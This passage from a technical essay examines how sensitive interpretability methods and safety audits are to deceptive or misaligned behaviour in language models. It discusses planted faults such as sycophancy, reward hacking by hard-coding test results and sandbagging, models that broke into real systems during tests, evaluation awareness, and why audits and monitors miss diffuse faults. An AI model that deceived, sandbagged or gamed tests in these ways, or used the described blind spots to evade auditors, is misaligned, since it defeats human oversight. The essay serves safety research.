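Evidence that a behaviour is spread out can also be misleading. Several different directions may be noisy or partial estimates of a shared one. Even if no single direction removes the behaviour, as in GPT-OSS, a small group of neurons that nobody has tested might still be responsible for it.

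### Does a coherent policy need a bottleneck?

One argument for expecting concentration is that a model's reply has to be consistent. If half of the network promoted refusing and the other half promoted complying, the reply would contradict itself. The information that determines whether the model refuses should therefore come together somewhere, and researchers could look for it there even if it came from thousands of components.

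Reblitz-Richardson's measurements give this argument some support. In all four models measured, the activity just before the reply varies in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and everything that influences the first word of the reply via that position has to pass through this activity.

But the marker at that position is the same for every prompt, which may partly explain why the activity there varies so little. A narrow channel also doesn't guarantee a single point of control. GPT-OSS has a narrow channel, yet no direction removed its refusals. Its reasoning can also change the decision after the prompt ends, so the information may come together repeatedly during a reply.

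Coherent behaviour doesn't always need a central decision. All the radiators in a building can come on during a cold night because each has its own thermostat. Likewise, a hundred attention heads could each respond to signs of harm in a request, and their outputs could add up to a consistent refusal even if no head combines the others' results.

The argument is stronger for a behaviour that depends on several facts at once. If a model lied only when the lie would help it and the user couldn't check, it would have to combine those two facts before acting. Something in the network must represent the combination, although several components could do so in parallel, as backup heads do for names.

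A bottleneck helps detection only if the method examines the right kind of unit. OLMo's refusal signal passes through one direction, but a search that scored heads separately would find dozens of mostly small contributions. The bottleneck argument is therefore a reason to look for directions at the point of decision, but not to treat a short list of heads or neurons as complete. Future models may not have such bottlenecks, since training pressure might favour mechanisms that are harder to detect.

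### Measuring how the behaviour declines

To find out how concentrated a behaviour is, researchers need to remove more and more components and plot how much of the behaviour is lost. A single result, such as the loss from removing five attention heads, can't show whether removing fifty more would reduce the behaviour further.

Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above zero, and the score's average across harmful requests is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. Without the contributing heads, the average would be −4. In the concentrated version, one head adds 5 and thirty others add 0.1 each. In the spread version, eighty heads add 0.1 each.

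| Heads removed, largest first | Concentrated: average score | Concentrated: refusals | Spread: average score | Spread: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | practically 100% | 4 | practically 100% |
| 1 | −1 | 16% | 3.9 | practically 100% |
| 20 | −2.9 | 0.2% | 2 | 98% |
| 40 | −4 | practically 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | −4 | practically 0% | −2 | 2% |

In the spread version, removing twenty of the eighty identical heads takes away a quarter of their total contribution but only 2% of the refusals. The refusal rate then collapses as more heads are removed, which could make the 20th to 60th heads look like a critical group. The average score falls in a straight line, so it doesn't give this impression. Researchers should therefore plot a graded measure, such as the log-odds of refusing, alongside the number of refusals.

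As with other group removals, researchers need to measure the curve on fresh prompts and compare it with the results of removing random sets of the same size. Ranking the remaining components again after each removal would help find backup components. Removals should continue until the behaviour disappears or the model's text starts to become incoherent.

Each point also needs a detection limit. In Haseeb and Tahir's medical model, the confidence interval for the effect of replacing the top five heads implies a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. With a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, the detection limit is about 18 points. If replacing a sixth head lowered the rate of misaligned replies by 2 points, the effect would go undetected about 90% of the time, and twenty such heads could account for the entire original rate of 38.9%. The experiment used 16 replies to each of nine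 prompts. If the spread stayed the same, lowering the limit to 5 points would take about 120 prompts, and lowering it to 2 points would take over 700.

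## What a safety audit's null result should report

A safety audit's detection limit is harder to work out than a single experiment's, because an audit combines many tools and depends on the auditor's judgement. Researchers have tackled this by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

### Blind audits of planted faults

In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training by unintended means). Four attempts are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Because every team was looking for the same fault, the interval doesn't account for how the success rate would vary from one fault to another.

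In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Each behaviour has four versions, for a total of 56 models. Half learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. The team then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

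The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another AI writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another AI writes many prompts that make the model produce the user's next message | 53.2% |
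| Another AI writes many openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or alter internal activity helped only with the easiest models.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
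| Conversations | Weaker | within 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped a lot in one case. The unaided agent discovered a model's trained scepticism of AI regulation in only one attempt out of 16. With the autoencoder's features, which pointed to AI governance, it succeeded in eight. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent discover this, but making the model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 attempts out of 16, depending on the version.

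Some audits failed even though the tool had found relevant evidence. In models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An audit's sensitivity therefore depends partly on how likely the auditor is to understand what a tool has found, which can't be calculated from prompts and standard errors.

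### Why the hit rate is only a rough guide

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark has no clean model to serve as a blank. Ten guesses might sometimes match a behaviour by luck, and the success rates don't show how often an auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. There is also less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average over 14 behaviours has a standard error of about 8 points, even if the agent makes a thousand attempts at each.

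The larger problem is that planted faults may differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, which could make the benchmark's models easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. As far as anyone knows, the benchmark contains no faults spread over thousands of small effects.

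*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that did include blanks. Auditors were given five models, two of which had been trained to sandbag, meaning to hide their abilities in tests. The other three, the blanks, did not sandbag but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes of internal activity, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three blanks. The probes had correctly flagged a sandbagger, but they also responded to the odd habits, and the auditors could not reliably tell whether a signal came from sandbagging or from a habit.

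In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. A single correct worked example restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but training sometimes improved the sound models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues decline to give detection rates because they had only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors. They also think their sandbaggers may be harder to catch than ones that arise by accident, since people designed them to fool auditors, so the bias may run in the opposite direction from *AuditBench*'s.

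Suppose, though, that an audit's sensitivity were known. If *p* is the probability of a fault before the audit, *s* the chance that the audit finds a fault that is there, and *f* the chance that it reports one that isn't, then

$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the probability of a fault before the audit, *p*, is 10% and the audit raises no false alarms. The best tool detects 58% of faults, so a clean result from it lowers the probability to 4.5%, nearly half the original value. With a detection rate of 22%, the average across tools for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers it only to 8%. If auditors also wrongly flagged a fifth of sound models, the 4.5% would become 5.5%.

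### Null results in risk reports

Developers have to draw conclusions about models in which nobody planted anything. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, has reviewed several such reports, and its objections have mostly concerned sensitivity. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised the possibility that Claude Opus 4 could do a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without the evaluations showing it.

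In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The review still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The absence of major incidents is also a null result, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate if people would have noticed them. However, people might not notice sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug.

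METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that none of the companies had observed long-term power-seeking goals in its models, but that the methods for detecting them might be overfitted. It also describes an interpretability result from an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, in which features associated with strategic manipulation were active while a model cheated on a task. A positive finding like this needs a blank, which is a measurement of how often the features are active in honest work, but it doesn't need a detection limit. If the features had been inactive, the system card would have needed a detection limit, along with evidence that the features become active when a model really is manipulating someone.

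Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes, among its numbered claims, that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experience of training processes designed adversarially, the particular training these models received, and the alignment assessment. It grades each of these in words such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The four can't be combined like independent measurements, because misalignment that escapes the assessment may also have escaped the assessments of earlier models, which would make a good record with those models weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations, along with misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and may be harder to find than expected.

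Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low". In METR's October response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

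Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The distinction they draw matters more than the rating. An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on finding the misalignment, but it weakens as models become more capable. It also relies on a null result, because Anthropic has to show that its models aren't hiding abilities, which the auditors in the sandbagging game failed to establish.

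The clearest positive control in these documents comes from a search of transcripts rather than a model's internals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns models that broke into real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An AI-run search found about 141,000 transcripts with possible internet access, and a scan of those found three incidents. The search had missed a further set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

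The second search found all four known incidents, so it could detect what the first had missed. Finding four out of four is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. All four also came from evaluations by the same partner, so an incident that looked different could have been less likely to pass the first stage. That stage discarded 98% of the transcripts before Claude read any of them, much as a pruning threshold discards edges.

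Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are generally too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Chemists give the same reason for preferring to report a measured value with its uncertainty rather than "not detected".

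### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Neel Nanda, a co-author of two of the guides to activation patching discussed earlier, expects neither interpretability nor behavioural testing to give high reliability for systems far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough meaning of "high". Some researchers hope that interpretability will succeed where behavioural tests fail, because a deceptive system can say whatever its developers want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal computation. Nanda once held this view and argued against it in 2025.

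Several of Nanda's reasons concern small and scattered effects. Features can be spread across many neurons, and autoencoders leave errors. Models also seem to have a "long tail" of special cases and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he says he can't be sure. If he is wrong, a search for strong components could succeed at everything else and still miss deception. He also doubts that anyone could prove that a model isn't deceptive, because it isn't clear whether understanding 99% of it, or even 99.99%, would be enough. He thinks we learn little from a search that finds no deception, though one that finds it is informative.

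One reply is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hiding in it. This is the most extreme form of the faithfulness test, and current explanations are far from passing it. Nanda added that the part we think we understand could also carry hidden information, for instance in the exact strengths of its features. Another reply is that if training tends to push models towards either thorough deception or cooperation, a coarse instrument would be enough, because it would only need to distinguish a high and rising level of deception from a low and falling one. The detection limit would then matter much less. But this assumes there is no stable middle ground, such as a model that deceives rarely and about one subject, and nobody has shown that the assumption holds.

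Nanda concludes that interpretability is worth having as one layer of defence among several. Probes that take little compute can flag suspicious activity for a slower check, and altering a model's internal representation of being tested could make behavioural tests more informative. How much a layer adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the others. Two audits that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their failures are independent, and 30% if both miss the same faults.

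*AuditBench* has some evidence on this. One of its tools gave the agent summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had held with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the agent using this tool with the agent working alone, over 64 attempts at each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Found by the agent alone | Found with Petri's summaries | At least one of two separate audits, if independent |
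|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 27% | 64% | 74% |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 94% | 58% | 97% |

The two audits miss different things, so running both would help. But giving the agent the summaries lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, because it spent its time on Petri's leads and asked fewer questions of its own. Combining the audits seems most useful when separate auditors run them and compare results afterwards.

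### Standards for reporting sensitivity

Researchers have proposed several figures that an audit could report with a null result, but most don't measure the smallest effect the audit would find.

| Proposal | What it gives the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (Méloux and colleagues) | Average overlap between circuits from resampled data, ideally above 0.8 | A stable circuit can omit every weak effect |
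| Certified intervals (Asiaee) | A range for an average effect, with a guaranteed error rate | Other prompts and interventions |
| Detection limits (Reblitz-Richardson) | The smallest effect a test could find | Combined effects, and error rates unless stated |
| Sensitivity criterion (*Criterion M4 — Sensitivity*) | How well a method separates the components of a known circuit from the rest | The size of the effects it misses |

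*Criterion M4 — Sensitivity*, part of a proposed set of validity standards for interpretability, requires an AUROC of at least 0.85 on a known circuit. It also requires a score based on precision (the share of flagged components that are really in the circuit) to beat random guessing. The indirect-object circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so guessing would score 26/144, or 0.18. A study that has not measured its sensitivity must report the criterion as only partially satisfied.

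A method can pass the main threshold and still fail to detect weak components. Suppose it ranks the 20 strongest heads of that circuit above everything else and places the other six at random. Its AUROC would be (20 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/26, or 0.88. This score would be the same whether the six missed heads had effects of 0.1 logits or 0.001.

The criterion also recommends a measure from signal detection theory:

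$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a rate to standard deviations of a normal distribution. *Criterion M4* treats a *d′* of 2 or more as good. With 5% false alarms, a method with a *d′* of 2 finds 64% of the real components. Currie's detection limit, which allows 5% false alarms and 5% misses, corresponds to a *d′* of 3.29. If a study planted effects of several sizes and reported *d′* for each, readers could find Currie's limit by looking for the effect size at which *d′* reaches 3.29.

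*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes instead that guidelines develop through continuous public review, where researchers post replications and negative results that don't fit in papers. Its early examples include running every method on null baselines, reporting the cases where it fails, and checking the recall of learned features. It warns against treating any checklist as proof of quality. That is reasonable for a young field, but readers of safety reports can't wait for the guidelines to mature, and a few numbers would already help them a great deal.

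### A template with an invented example

The table below gives a full report of a null result from an imaginary audit, using invented numbers. The audit checks whether a model falsely reports that software tests passed when it has a reason to lie. The tests have failed in both prompts of each pair, but only one prompt gives the model a reason to lie. The auditors copy each component's activity from the run without that reason into the run with the reason, and record how much the model's preference for "passed" falls.

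| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and inputs | False reports of passed tests; 400 independent pairs of prompts |
| Output measure | Logit for "passed" minus logit for "failed" |
| Components and method | 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, patched exactly, one at a time |
| Blank | Swaps between prompts that both lack a reason to lie: average effect near zero, spread 0.2 logits |
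| Critical level | 0.039 logits (5% chance of any false alarm in 1,056 one-sided tests) |
| Detection limit for one component | 0.055 logits (5% chance of a miss) |
| Positive control, strong | 40 planted effects of 0.055 logits each: found 37 |
| Positive control, spread out | 80 planted effects of 0.025 logits each: found 6 one at a time, but measured 1.9 of the 2 logits when patching all 80 together |
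| Result | No component above the critical level; largest measured effect 0.031 logits |
| Bound on the summed remainder | All components patched together: 0.08 logits, standard error 0.10, so below 0.24 at 95% confidence |
| Bound on opposing effects | Absolute effects could add up to 2.8 logits |
| Not tested | Single edges and learned features; backups that respond only when other components are missing; other reasons to lie; long conversations; prompts that the model recognises as tests |

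The audit should report the two positive controls together. The first confirms the detection limit, since three misses out of 40 are about what a 5% miss rate would produce. The second shows that the search for single components would probably miss a behaviour spread over 80 heads, and that the joint patch would detect it.

A bound in logits is hard to interpret until it is translated into behaviour. Suppose that on failed tests, when the model has no reason to lie, the score averages −3 with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and that the model reports "passed" whenever the score is above zero. It would then make a false report 0.13% of the time. A shift of 0.24 logits, the largest that the audit can't rule out, would raise this to 0.29%. Over a million failed tests, that is about 1,500 extra false reports, and the developer can decide whether that is acceptable.

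Patching every head and MLP at once nearly reproduces the run without the reason to lie, so an ordinary behavioural test would give about the same bound, 0.24. The internal search adds information about individual heads and MLPs, including effects that cancel out on these prompts but might not on other kinds of prompts.

We can bound such opposing effects using the sum of squared effects, as we did earlier for the remainder. If the squared measurements add up to exactly what noise alone would produce, and the errors are independent, the true squared effects could still total 0.0076. Spread evenly over 1,056 components, that allows positive and negative effects whose sizes add up to 2.8 logits, with each component contributing less than 0.003. Lowering the bound to 0.28 logits would take 40,000 pairs of prompts.
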